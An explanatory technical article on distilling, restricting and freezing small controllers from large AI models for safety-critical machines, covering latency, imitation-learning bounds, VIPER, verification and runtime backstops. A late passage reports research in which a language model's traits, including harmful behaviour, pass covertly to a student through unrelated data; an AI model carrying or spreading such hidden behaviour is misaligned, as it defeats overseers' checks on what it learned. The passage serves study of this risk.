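# Replacing a general AI model with a small, fixed one in safety-critical control

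## The control loop, the general model and its narrow replacement

Safety-critical control is the use of a computer to operate a machine whose failure can kill people, destroy property or harm the environment, such as a car, an aircraft, an infusion pump or a chemical plant. Until recently, engineers wrote nearly all control software for one machine and one job. Another option now is a general model, a large learned AI model that handles many tasks and copes with unfamiliar situations. One example is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text together. Developers can connect the general model to the controls, or they can use it to produce a much smaller model, limit that model's inputs and outputs, and fix its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) before it enters service.

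The small model is normally less capable than the general model but more predictable. Capability and predictability each cover several properties, though, and a developer can get one kind of predictability without any of the others.

### A car that keeps its lane

A control loop is a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that repeats while the machine runs. In a lane-keeping car, for example, a camera photographs the road, and software calculates from the image that the car is 30 cm left of the lane centre and pointing slightly to the left. The controller sets a small steering angle to the right, a motor turns the wheel, and a twentieth of a second later the next image shows the effect of the correction.

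The policy is the rule that maps what the controller senses to the action it takes. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, write it as a function *u*: *X* → ℝ*ᵐ*, from the set *X* of possible machine states to a list of *m* control values. A policy can be as short as "steer against the offset and against the heading error, in fixed proportions", which will hold a car in a well-marked lane at moderate speed. A neural network with ten billion weights is also a policy and does the same job in the control loop.

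Engineers call the loop closed because each action changes the next input, which also means errors can build up. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a heading error of one degree moves the car sideways about half a metre every second. A good policy corrects the error within a few cycles, but one trained only on well-centred driving may respond badly once the car is off centre and push it further out, where the inputs are even less like those in its training.

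When the control loop fails, the machine needs a safe state, which is a condition in which it does no harm. A factory robot can stop. A car on a motorway has to stop where traffic will not hit it, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. The machine also has to be able to reach its safe state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

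### The cost of a slow answer

A deadline is the latest time at which an answer is still useful. *SlackDrive* (2026), a method for adjusting how much computation a driving model uses, gives no credit for a prediction that arrives after the time limit, however good it is. In the simulator used for *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), the car needs a command every 50 ms. At 30 m/s, it travels 1.5 m in that time, and 30 m if an answer takes one second.

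Published answer times for driving models fall on both sides of that figure. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, measured Alpamayo 1.5, an openly released model with ten billion weights, at 717 ms per answer on a workstation graphics processor. They cut this to 151 ms, mainly by reusing earlier computation and drafting the model's reasoning in blocks. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) reports 1.10 s for its GroundAct model on a data-centre processor, and *AutoMoT* (2026) compares its design with several older ones. Hardware differs between the rows below, so the times can't be used to rank the models. Each distance is speed multiplied by answer time.

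| Driving model | Time per answer | Distance at 30 m/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMMA | 7.68 s | 230 m | *AutoMoT* |
| GroundAct | 1.10 s | 33 m | *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* |
| Alpamayo 1.5, before acceleration | 0.717 s | 21.5 m | Li and colleagues |
| SimLingo | 0.430 s | 12.9 m | *AutoMoT* |
| Alpamayo 1.5, after acceleration | 0.151 s | 4.5 m | Li and colleagues |
| AutoMoT, asynchronous mode | 0.037 s | 1.1 m | *AutoMoT* |

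The car follows an earlier plan over those metres. GroundAct's plans reach 6.4 s ahead, and its developers suggest refreshing the plan about once a second while a faster, simpler controller follows it. A one-second-old plan is nearly as good as a new one on an empty straight road, but it can't account for a child who stepped out after the camera took the picture. AutoMoT's 37 ms figure also needs careful interpretation, because the fast part of the model reuses reasoning that the slow part finished earlier.

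Driving performance depends heavily on how developers fill the gap between the large model's outputs. Some simulated driving systems call the large model only on every other cycle and repeat the previous command in between, so half of all commands are not based on the newest image. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* replaces the repeats with a small network that takes 32 ms to run. On every cycle, the network uses the current image and the large model's most recent analysis of the scene. Route completion in the simulator rose from 37% to 94%.

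### Distilling, restricting and freezing

Producing "a small frozen model" involves three operations, though people often speak of it as a single step. A developer can carry out any of the three without the other two.

Developers distill a model by training a small student to reproduce the outputs of a large teacher. Although smaller, the student may still take in every camera image and issue every command that the teacher could. Developers can also make a model answer faster without distilling it. Li and colleagues, for example, made Alpamayo almost five times faster and kept the full-size model.

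Restricting a model limits the inputs that reach it and the actions it can take. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to write down a learned component's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, and to use this to constrain the data in training and in operation. A model of any size can be restricted. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four unmodified general models drove a real Toyota Corolla around a car park, but only through commands for steering, speed and duration. The test software refused speeds above 3.5 m/s and reduced other excessive requests to the car's limits, and the car braked whenever a command ran out.

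A frozen model doesn't change in use, whatever its size. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. A developer of learned AI may collect data in service and train an update, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. Nobody can qualify every version of a learning AI in advance, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. A tiny student model that keeps adjusting its weights on the road counts as learning AI, even though it is small. The model in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* is frozen, although it has seven billion weights.

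A model with fixed weights can still behave differently from one attempt to the next if it has a memory. In DrivingBench, the general models kept a record of their earlier attempts in the same conversation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra commanded speeds of up to 1.5 m/s on its first attempt and no more than 0.8 m/s on its second, though nobody had retrained it. The stored conversation is part of such a model's input, so reproducing its behaviour requires saving the conversation as well as the weights.

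### Four checks for predictability

The weakest useful form of predictability is repeatability, which means that the same input always gives the same output. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats any trained model that no longer learns as deterministic in this sense. This is true of the mathematical function, but not always of the software that runs it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that many general models pick each word of their output by a weighted random draw, so a fixed model can give different answers to the same question. Turning off the randomness does not fully solve this, because processors round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes work showing that better software can remove much of the remaining variation. A large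 model can therefore be made repeatable, but this takes engineering work and slows the model somewhat. Repeatability mostly helps with testing and accident investigation. A camera almost never delivers exactly the same image twice, and repeatability does not guarantee similar outputs for similar images.

Timing needs a separate check, based on the worst-case execution time, which is the longest a computation can take on its hardware. An average is a poor guide to this figure. Models that write out their reasoning before acting are harder to fit within a time limit, since more words take more time. The AutoMoT comparison lists another driving model, AutoVLA, at 1.07 s in its fast mode and 10.5 s in its slow mode.

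Bounding the output is the simplest way to make a model more predictable. If a steering command *u* has to lie between −1 and 1, one line of code after the model enforces it: σ(*u*) = max(−1, min(1, *u*)). Hobbs and colleagues call this clamping, and it works whatever produced *u*. But every car's steering range includes turning the wheel fully left, which causes a crash on a motorway. Bounds have to depend on speed and surroundings to improve safety much.

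The strongest check is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a region, whereas testing can only sample that region. For the lane-keeping car, the property might be that the command steers back towards the centre at every speed from 10 to 30 m/s and every offset up to a metre. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report that existing tools can handle realistic networks of the size common in control and perception, including a learned emergency-braking controller. They consider direct proof about an entire general model problematic, because such models are large, partly random and open-ended in what they take in. Small size therefore matters most for this check. The proof still covers only the stated region. If it also predicts how the car moves, it relies on a mathematical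 model of the car, and the guarantee may not hold on a wet road if that model leaves out wet roads.

### Three meanings of capability

Most benchmarks measure average performance, which is the easiest part of a large model's capability to preserve in a small one, but a poor guide to safety. Suppose one input in 10,000 shows a stationary fire engine in the lane, and the small model gets all of these inputs wrong. Its average score falls by 0.01 percentage points. By contrast, Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation reserves the term "extremely improbable" for failures with a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

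Performance in rare cases therefore has to be tested separately, on conditions that somebody has thought of and collected. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and what the limits of the intended operational domain are.

The remaining kind of capability is responding to situations nobody foresaw. No test set can contain these situations, so the best available evidence is indirect, such as how a model handles a task it had little or no training for. The main argument for general models depends on this capability. The four general models in DrivingBench had probably not been trained specifically to drive, yet one of them completed the course. Zheng and colleagues caution that a strong benchmark score does not show that the whole system will fail safely when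 conditions change. This applies to models of every size.

### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement to describe is direct control, in which the general model's answers go straight to the actuators. DrivingBench comes close to a pure case of this. GPT-6 Astra finished the 127 m course on its second attempt, 4 minutes 44 seconds after its first command. A person would need less than a minute. None of the other three models got past 45% of the course. The median wait before a driving command ranged from 4.9 s to 22.2 s depending on the model, and Astra's commands typically took effect about 4 m past the point where the camera took the latest image. Each model had only one trial, so the ranking may change with more trials, but these waits are too far above a 50 ms deadline for chance to explain the gap.

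A narrow frozen model can also act alone. It can meet short deadlines and is small enough for proof, but it has no backup outside its input region. Small size also does not remove every obstacle to approval. According to the FAA roadmap, engineers cannot trace a network's weights back to written requirements, as they do with ordinary software code, and the roadmap's example has only thousands of weights. EASA's March 2024 guidance initially excluded learned components from the most critical functions. The agency has since put a successor out for comment. According to EASA (2026), it extends the guidance to more learning techniques and to automation with no human present.

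In the third arrangement, a learned model, large or small, acts with a backstop, a separate and simpler part that can block or override its commands. US Air Force F-16s carry a backstop designed to prevent collisions with the ground. In May 2016, when a student pilot passed out, it levelled the jet's wings and pulled the jet up. The main controller in that case was a human, but the backstop's operation did not depend on that. Hobbs and colleagues conclude more generally that a backstop gets no harder to check as the main controller grows more complex, but they do not accept it as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

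The last arrangement uses the general model only before the machine operates. The model can serve as the teacher for a student model, and the FAA roadmap already lists generating other AI models as a use of AI in aircraft design. It can also help to write tests. In TARGET, a tool described by Zheng and colleagues, a language model turns traffic rules into a compact formal notation. Conventional software then checks the result and builds driving scenarios from it. Engineers have weeks to examine such output instead of milliseconds, but the vehicle has no general model to draw on when something new appears on the road.

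Real systems mix these arrangements. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* describes a system that runs a large, slow model alongside a small, fast one. Waymo's robotaxis run learned driving models on board. In DrivingBench, a human driver kept a foot over the brake and ended all ten failed attempts.

### Why a microcontroller is easier to check

A backstop can be no more reliable than the computer it runs on. A microcontroller is a small computer on a single chip, with one or more processor cores, memory for its program and data, and connections to sensors and motors. It often runs one program from power-on to power-off. Washing machines, pacemakers and brake systems contain microcontrollers.

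The computer that runs a large driving model is much more complex. Alpamayo 1.5 needs about 31.6 GB of memory before compression, and for each answer the main processor sends hundreds of small jobs to the graphics processor. The model also depends on an operating system, drivers and numerical libraries, and an update to any of them can change the timing or the rounding. No one can read all of that code, let alone follow every path through it.

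On a microcontroller, an engineer can often find the longest path through a program and work out how long it takes, because the program may run to a few hundred or a few thousand lines, has a fixed amount of memory and doesn't share the processor with other software. Small neural networks fit on such chips too. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) describes one that classifies human movement. Its predictions were identical to the last bit on an 8-bit and a 16-bit chip of different design. The 16-bit chip used 65% of its 20 ms time budget, but this time was measured, which is weaker evidence than a worst case derived from the code.

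A chip this small can check the speed, the steering angle and how fast the angle is changing against fixed limits, but it cannot interpret a camera image as well as a large driving model can. The open-source driving software openpilot runs such checks on a microcontroller board called the panda, which sits between the driving computer and the car. The limits themselves must be right, because if an engineer sets the steering limit too high, the chip will enforce the wrong limit every time.

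## Training the small model from the large one

Distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher), usually gives a better small controller than training directly on the task, because the teacher can label as many situations as the developer cares to generate and its outputs hold more information than a bare correct answer. The developer first chooses the student's form, then records what the teacher does in many situations and fits the student to those records. Next, the student runs the machine, normally in a simulator, the teacher labels the situations the student got into, and the developer fits the student again. Controllers often need these later rounds, although a model that sorts photographs can do without them.

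### The student's form

The small model is usually a neural network, which can accept many inputs and give smooth outputs such as a steering angle. Larger networks are harder to check. *MAGNets* (Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) reported that proof tools rarely coped with more than 300 to 400 neurons. Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe tools that have raised this limit, but proofs about larger networks still take longer.

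A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the car more than 20 cm left of centre?", that ends in an action. Each path through the tree is a short list of inequalities, which standard solvers handle well. Trees are better suited to choosing between a few actions than to choosing from a continuous range, although a developer can end each path with a small formula instead of a fixed action.

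Low-degree polynomials also suit proof, but they may fit the teacher poorly, and proving properties of higher-degree ones requires much more computation. One compromise is to fit a rough polynomial and train a small network to correct its errors. A short program is the easiest form for an engineer to read, but somebody has to decide in advance what the program may contain.

The student doesn't need the same inputs as the teacher. In an experiment with the video game Pong, the teacher's input was the screen image, while the student received seven numbers describing the motion of the ball and the paddle. The simpler input makes the student far smaller, but another component has to measure those numbers. In a car, that component would be a perception system, which would make errors of its own.

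### The distillation loss

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The standard loss for distillation comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. It applies to models that choose among a fixed list of options. Such a model gives each option *i* a score *zᵢ* and converts the scores into probabilities:

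*qᵢ*(τ) = exp(*zᵢ*/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/τ)

The temperature τ is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probabilities out. Suppose a driving teacher gives "brake" a score of 6, "hold speed" 3 and "accelerate" 0. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At τ = 3 they are 67%, 24% and 9%. The order is the same, but the higher temperature shows the student much more clearly that holding speed was a less serious mistake than accelerating. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) gives a related reason for using probabilities: two options with high probability suggest that the input lies near the boundary between them, which a single correct label would hide.

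The full loss has two terms:

*L* = α · τ² · *H*(*p*(τ), *q*(τ)) + (1 − α) · *H*(*y*, *q*(1))

Here *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities, *q* for the student's and *y* for the correct answer. *H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ* is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the target. The first term trains the student to match the teacher at the raised temperature, and the second trains it to match the correct answer at τ = 1, the temperature it will use in service. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with considerably less weight on the correct answers than on the teacher. The factor τ² is needed because raising the temperature scales the first term's effect on the student's weights by about 1/τ², so without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance.

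On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, which made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after training that included the large network's outputs. The ordinary small network had no safeguard against memorising its training images, so part of the gain may come from the large network's outputs providing one. For small networks with 300 or more units per layer, any temperature above 8 worked about equally well. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, probably because a network that small can't match all of the large network's scores and performs better when training ignores those for the least likely answers.

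Controllers often need a simpler loss. A steering angle is a continuous value, so developers commonly minimise the squared difference between the student's angle and the teacher's. Often no correct answer exists, so the teacher's output is the only target.

### Why copying recorded driving fails

The simplest way to train the student is behaviour cloning, which means recording what the teacher does and fitting the student to the recording. The recording contains only situations the teacher got into, so a student that drifts outside them has no example of how to get back.

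*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard analysis. Let *e* be the probability that the student picks a different action from the teacher in a situation from the teacher's runs, and let *T* be the number of steps in a run. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The student can make its first mistake at any of the *T* steps, with a probability of about *e* at each, and may then do badly on all the remaining steps, of which there are at most *T*. Its total cost therefore exceeds the teacher's by at most *eT*². In some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of *T*, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

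Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. In the first round, the teacher runs the machine and the developer trains a student on the recording. In the second, the student runs the machine, and the developer records what the teacher would have done in each situation the student reached. The developer adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new student on all of it and repeats the process. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this as, in effect, asking the expert whether it agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done. The teacher can also take some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor first student doesn't fill the data with situations that a better one would never meet.

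If the student's action then differs from the teacher's with probability *e* in the situations the student reaches itself, the extra cost is at most *uTe*, where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The bounds below are for *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 1,000, which is 50 seconds of driving at 20 commands a second.

| Training data | Bound on extra cost | Value |
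|---|---|---|
| Teacher's runs only | *eT*² | 1,000 |
| Student's runs, *u* = 1 | *uTe* | 1 |
| Student's runs, *u* = 5 | *uTe* | 5 |
| Student's runs, no recovery possible (*u* = 1,000) | *uTe* | 1,000 |

The first bound excludes no outcome, because at most 1,000 steps can go wrong in a run of 1,000. A student that agrees with the teacher 99.9% of the time has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 1,000 steps. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake, and an average of about 368 steps go wrong.

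The better figures depend on several assumptions. The teacher has to be available during training and give good answers in situations it would never have got into itself. The machine has to be able to recover from the student's mistakes. A car can recover from drifting 30 cm but not from driving off a bridge, as the last row shows. The student has to be able to reach a low *e* on its own runs, which are usually more varied than the teacher's. The proof for DAgger also assumes a loss with a single lowest point and a number of training rounds that grows with *T*. Neural networks and decision trees don't meet the first condition, so for them the method has good experimental support but no such guarantee.

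In the racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller to steer from a tiny version of the screen image, with a human as the teacher. Training on more laps of human driving didn't reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because most laps looked alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles. Its teacher always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings contained no examples of getting free.

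### When cloning is enough

Two later results seem to disagree about how serious the problem is. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the growth with the square of *T* comes partly from the older method of analysis and the choice of loss. If the student uses the same rule at every step and trains on the logarithmic loss, which penalises it more the lower the probability it gave to the teacher's action, the data it needs grow only in proportion to *T*. If the total reward for a run also has a fixed maximum, the data need not grow with *T* at all. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs didn't make the clones worse.

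*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion for controllers with continuous outputs, such as a steering angle or a motor voltage. It constructs a family of control problems in which the machine is stable, meaning that disturbances die away on their own, and the teacher is smooth and predictable. Even then, a smooth, deterministic student trained only on recordings can make exponentially larger errors in operation than on the recordings. The proof uses pairs of machines that look the same in the teacher's data but need different corrections, so any student that copies the teacher well will destabilise one of the two. If the machine is unstable, no method that relies on recordings alone can avoid the problem in the worst case.

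The two results rest on different assumptions. Foster and colleagues mainly study the case in which some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher exactly. A developer who picks a student a thousand times smaller than its teacher can't assume this. Simchowitz and colleagues prove their result for problems they constructed, so it may not hold for an ordinary car, and the simulated walker also had continuous outputs. But their negative result covers smooth, deterministic students, which engineers prefer because they are easier to test and prove things about. The known ways to avoid the problem have drawbacks. A student can commit to several actions at a time, which delays its response to new images, or choose its actions partly at random in a complicated way, which makes its behavior no longer repeatable.

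Sufficiently varied recordings and knowledge of how the machine moves also help. A developer who owns the teacher and has a simulator can avoid the difficulty more directly by running the student in simulation and recording the teacher's action for each situation the student reaches. This is much easier with a model as the teacher than with a human. The safety argument then depends partly on the simulator's quality, because the student learns to recover from its errors there.

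### VIPER: weighting the states where mistakes are costly

DAgger treats every disagreement between student and teacher as equally bad, but a slightly wrong speed that hardly matters on an empty road can be fatal just behind a stationary lorry. A small student will make some mistakes, so it helps to train it to make them where they do little harm. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that uses this idea to turn a neural-network teacher into a decision tree.

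VIPER needs a teacher that can estimate the value of actions as well as choose them. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the teacher's estimate of the total future reward if the machine takes action *a* in state *s* and the teacher chooses every action after that. *V*(*s*) is the same estimate if the teacher also chooses the first action.

1. Run the current student several times and record every state it reaches. In the first round, run the teacher.
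2. Look up the teacher's action in each of these states and add the pairs to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state the weight *w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*), the loss from taking the worst possible action there.
4. Draw a new training set from all the data, choosing each pair with a probability in proportion to its weight.
5. Fit a decision tree to that set with CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm.

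If the worst action loses 1 point on the empty road and 100 points behind the lorry, the lorry state will appear in the training set 100 times as often as the empty-road state, relative to their shares of the data. The tree then uses its limited number of tests on braking. After the last round, the developer keeps the tree that did best in validation.

In Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every test game by the maximum 21 points, as its teacher did. Plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. The smaller tree was also quicker to analyse. Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs could shift before the chosen action changed, which took under 3 seconds per state for the VIPER tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the DAgger tree. For a neural network that played the same game, the proof tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed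 out after an hour on a fifth.

On cart-pole, the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a decision tree with a single test and two outcomes earned the full reward. A solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole would stay up, but only for the first ten time steps and with a simplified model of the cart's motion. Half-cheetah, a harder task that involves controlling a simulated running robot, needed a tree with 9,757 nodes, which earned 4% less reward than its teacher.

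In a simplified Pong where the paddle only has to keep the ball in play, a 31-node tree scored perfectly in testing. But the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavered and could miss the ball. The teacher did not fail from that position, so the distillation had introduced a fault that testing missed. Bastani and colleagues fixed it in two separate ways, by adding one condition to the tree and by lengthening the paddle, and in each case could then prove that the tree never loses.

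These results are eight years old and come from games with a handful of input numbers. VIPER's weights also come from the teacher's estimates. If the teacher doesn't recognise a stationary fire engine as dangerous, the weight will be low and the student will be trained on few examples of it. A vision-language model that writes out a driving plan has no *Q* function. Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the teacher's action probabilities when *Q* is missing, but this relies on a particular way of training the teacher, and a general model's probabilities may be a poor guide to how serious a mistake would be.

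### Training a student for easy proof

A small student can still be hard to prove safe. In *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, Fan, Huang and colleagues looked at another property, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input. If the constant is 10, moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.1. Proof tools follow a range of possible positions forward in time and add a safety margin at every step. With a large constant, the margins can grow until they overlap an obstacle, even when the car would never come near one.

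At each training step, the method tries to both match the teacher and lower the constant. When these goals call for broadly similar changes to the weights, it takes a direction halfway between them. When they conflict, it prioritizes matching the teacher until the error is small enough, then lowering the constant.

The test case was a simulated car that had to steer round an obstacle to a target area. The teacher and student networks were the same size, each with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The proof tool ReachNN gave these results.

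| Network | Lipschitz constant | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 244.3 | No proof, stopped at step 15 | 13 hours |
| First student | 100.0 | No proof, stopped at step 34 | 3.8 hours |
| Second student | 13.1 | Proof complete at step 40 | 1.3 hours |

In ordinary simulation, all three networks appeared to reach the target safely, so although the second student was easier to prove safe, this evidence does not show that it was safer. It steered more gently than the teacher and passed closer to the obstacle, so the developer gained a proof but lost some physical margin. The gain also depended on the verification tool, since another tool, Verisig, failed to complete a proof even for a student with a constant of 17.1.

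Dey and colleagues instead split the student into parts. Their MAGNets method adds a narrow layer near the end of the teacher, trains a separate tiny network of at most 16 neurons to reproduce each value in that layer, and combines the results with a few linear equations copied from the teacher. A proof tool can then analyze each network separately. Across 16 simulated tasks, the students had on average one ninth as many weights as their teachers. The table compares some of these students with a single network of the same tiny size, which Dey and colleagues trained with DAgger. Higher rewards are better.

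| Task | Teacher | Group of tiny networks | One tiny network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 97 |
| Two-legged walker | 294 | 281 | −14 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,807 | 4,570 | −92 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 4,533 | 4,287 | 882 |
| Acrobot (swinging arm) | −61.6 | −76.8 | −70 |

The comparison shows that DAgger can't make up for a student being too small, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of splitting, because the group has more neurons in total than the single network. The checking method is hard to scale to tasks with many inputs. For a task with two inputs, Dey and colleagues divided the possible input values into 252 rectangles and calculated which actions the student could take in each. Dividing each of the half-cheetah's 17 inputs into ten intervals would give 10¹⁷ cells.

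The teacher in each of these experiments was a network or a conventional optimal controller for a single task, not a general model. The results show that a small student can replace a larger specialist, which is an easier test than replacing a model that handles many tasks.

### The tokamak controller

In the best-known case of a small learned controller running large physical equipment, the larger network helped in a different way. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network in a simulator and then used it to run the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas. The plasma is unstable, so the controller has to keep adjusting the magnets.

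The training used two networks. The actor, a small feedforward network without memory, turned 92 measurements into voltages for 19 magnetic coils. The critic, a larger network with memory, estimated how well things would go after each action, and training adjusted the actor to raise that estimate. The actor had to produce a command every 100 microseconds, a deadline the critic didn't face because it ran only in the simulator. As in distillation, the larger network helped train the small one and then played no part in operation, but this wasn't distillation because the actor didn't copy the critic's outputs.

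Before an experiment, the team compiled the actor, with its weights fixed, into a program for the machine's control computer. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed over to the actor at a set time. The actor then held several plasma shapes, including one with two separate plasmas in the vessel, without further training on the real machine. To achieve this, the team had penalised the actor during training for entering conditions where they didn't trust the simulator.

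Accuracy was a weakness of the early controllers. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey and colleagues (2023) reported up to 65% better shape accuracy in simulation and at least three times faster training on new tasks, then ran tests on TCV. The tokamak case shows that a small frozen network can control a fast, unstable machine that its developers can simulate well. It tells us little about driving, where the difficulty comes from other people and unfamiliar objects, which no simulator based on well-understood physics covers.

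### What else passes to the student

A student can learn about things its developer left out of the training data. Hinton and colleagues removed every image of the digit 3 from the data they used to train a student from their large network. After they corrected one setting that made the student too reluctant to answer "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. The probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits had conveyed enough about what a 3 looks like. This can be useful in a controller, because the student may cope with situations missing from its data. But it also means a developer can't reliably prevent a behaviour by leaving it out of the data.

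The student also copies the teacher's faults. Bastani and colleagues found that their first cart-pole teacher earned a perfect reward without being stable in the engineering sense, and the tree they distilled from it had the same defect. They got a stable tree only after they switched to a conventional controller designed for stability as the teacher. Measuring the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which student and teacher choose the same action, would not have revealed the problem.

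It is harder to tell whether a developer can extract one narrow skill from a broadly trained model. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained networks on artificial puzzles in which some tasks combined the answers to simpler ones. Networks learned the combined tasks much faster when they trained on all the tasks than when they trained on a combined task alone, because the simpler tasks served as steps towards the combined ones. This supports training a large model broadly first and making the narrow one afterwards. They also found that a skill often doesn't sit in a separate part of the network that a developer can cut out. Even so, pruning, which removes parts of the large network and retrains the rest, could produce better narrow models than distillation did.

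A pruned model keeps some of the large model's weights, which makes it more likely to pick up the large model's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same base model on the lists. The share of answers in which this copy named the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 12% to about 60%, although the lists contained nothing about animals. In a similar test, a model trained to behave harmfully passed on some of that behaviour. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

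This also happens outside language. In the same paper, a small image network started from the same initial weights as its teacher and trained only on the teacher's meaningless extra outputs for images of random noise. It then recognised more than half of the handwritten digits in a test. The mathematical argument also depends on shared starting weights. Given those, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs on any data will tend to move the student towards the teacher in other respects.

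Starting the small model from random weights may also keep it from inheriting unwanted abilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began with models trained to stop showing some ability. A little further training usually brings such an ability back, because the weights that produce it are still there. When Lee and colleagues trained a randomly initialised student on the suppressed model's outputs, the student kept the wanted behaviour and was much harder to retrain in the unwanted one. A variant that starts from a partly scrambled copy of the suppressed model matched a model that had never seen the unwanted material, using 60 to 80% of the compute needed to train one from scratch. The method works only if the teacher has already stopped displaying the ability, because the student copies the teacher's outputs.

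These language-model results apply only partly to controllers. A decision tree or polynomial shares no weights with its teacher, so the mechanism that Cloud and colleagues describe can't work the same way. A driving student that starts as a shortened copy of a vision-language model is more exposed to that mechanism. A controller that outputs only a steering angle and a speed can't express most of what a language model might pass on to it, but it can still brake late because its teacher did. Training a network of a few thousand weights from random starting values takes very little compute, and it removes the shared starting point, the one condition on which the hidden transfer in these experiments depended.

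## Measuring what the small model has lost

A student that matched its teacher closely in training can still operate a machine badly, so developers need to compare the two afterwards. They can count how often the student chooses the teacher's action, find the largest difference between the two outputs, or let the student run the machine and observe the results. A student can do well on any one of these measures and badly on the others.

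### Agreement, deviation and outcome

The agreement rate is the simplest to measure. The developer gives both models the same *N* stored inputs and calculates

*A* = (number of inputs on which the actions match) / *N*

This needs no simulator and takes little time. For a continuous output such as a steering angle, the developer also has to choose a tolerance, perhaps half a degree, within which two angles count as a match. The result depends on where the inputs came from. Inputs recorded while the teacher was in control leave out situations that only the student would drift into. DAgger fills the same gap during training.

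Like DAgger, the agreement rate gives every mistake the same weight. In the invented example below, a teacher and a student each choose between braking, holding speed and accelerating for each of 10,000 inputs.

| Situation | Inputs | Matching actions | Agreement | Usual effect of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 9,000 | 8,960 | 99.6% | Slightly wrong speed |
| Following other traffic | 900 | 890 | 98.9% | Uncomfortable gap |
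| Stationary vehicle ahead | 100 | 50 | 50% | Collision |
| All inputs | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% | |

This student matches the teacher's action 99% of the time overall, but for only half of the stationary vehicles. Another student could brake correctly for every stationary vehicle, make 100 harmless mistakes on the clear road and get exactly the same overall score. Splitting the results by situation reveals the problem only if stationary vehicles are a separate category.

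The largest deviation is the biggest gap between the student's output and the teacher's on any test input:

*D* = maxₓ |*u*ₛ(*x*) − *u*ₜ(*x*)|

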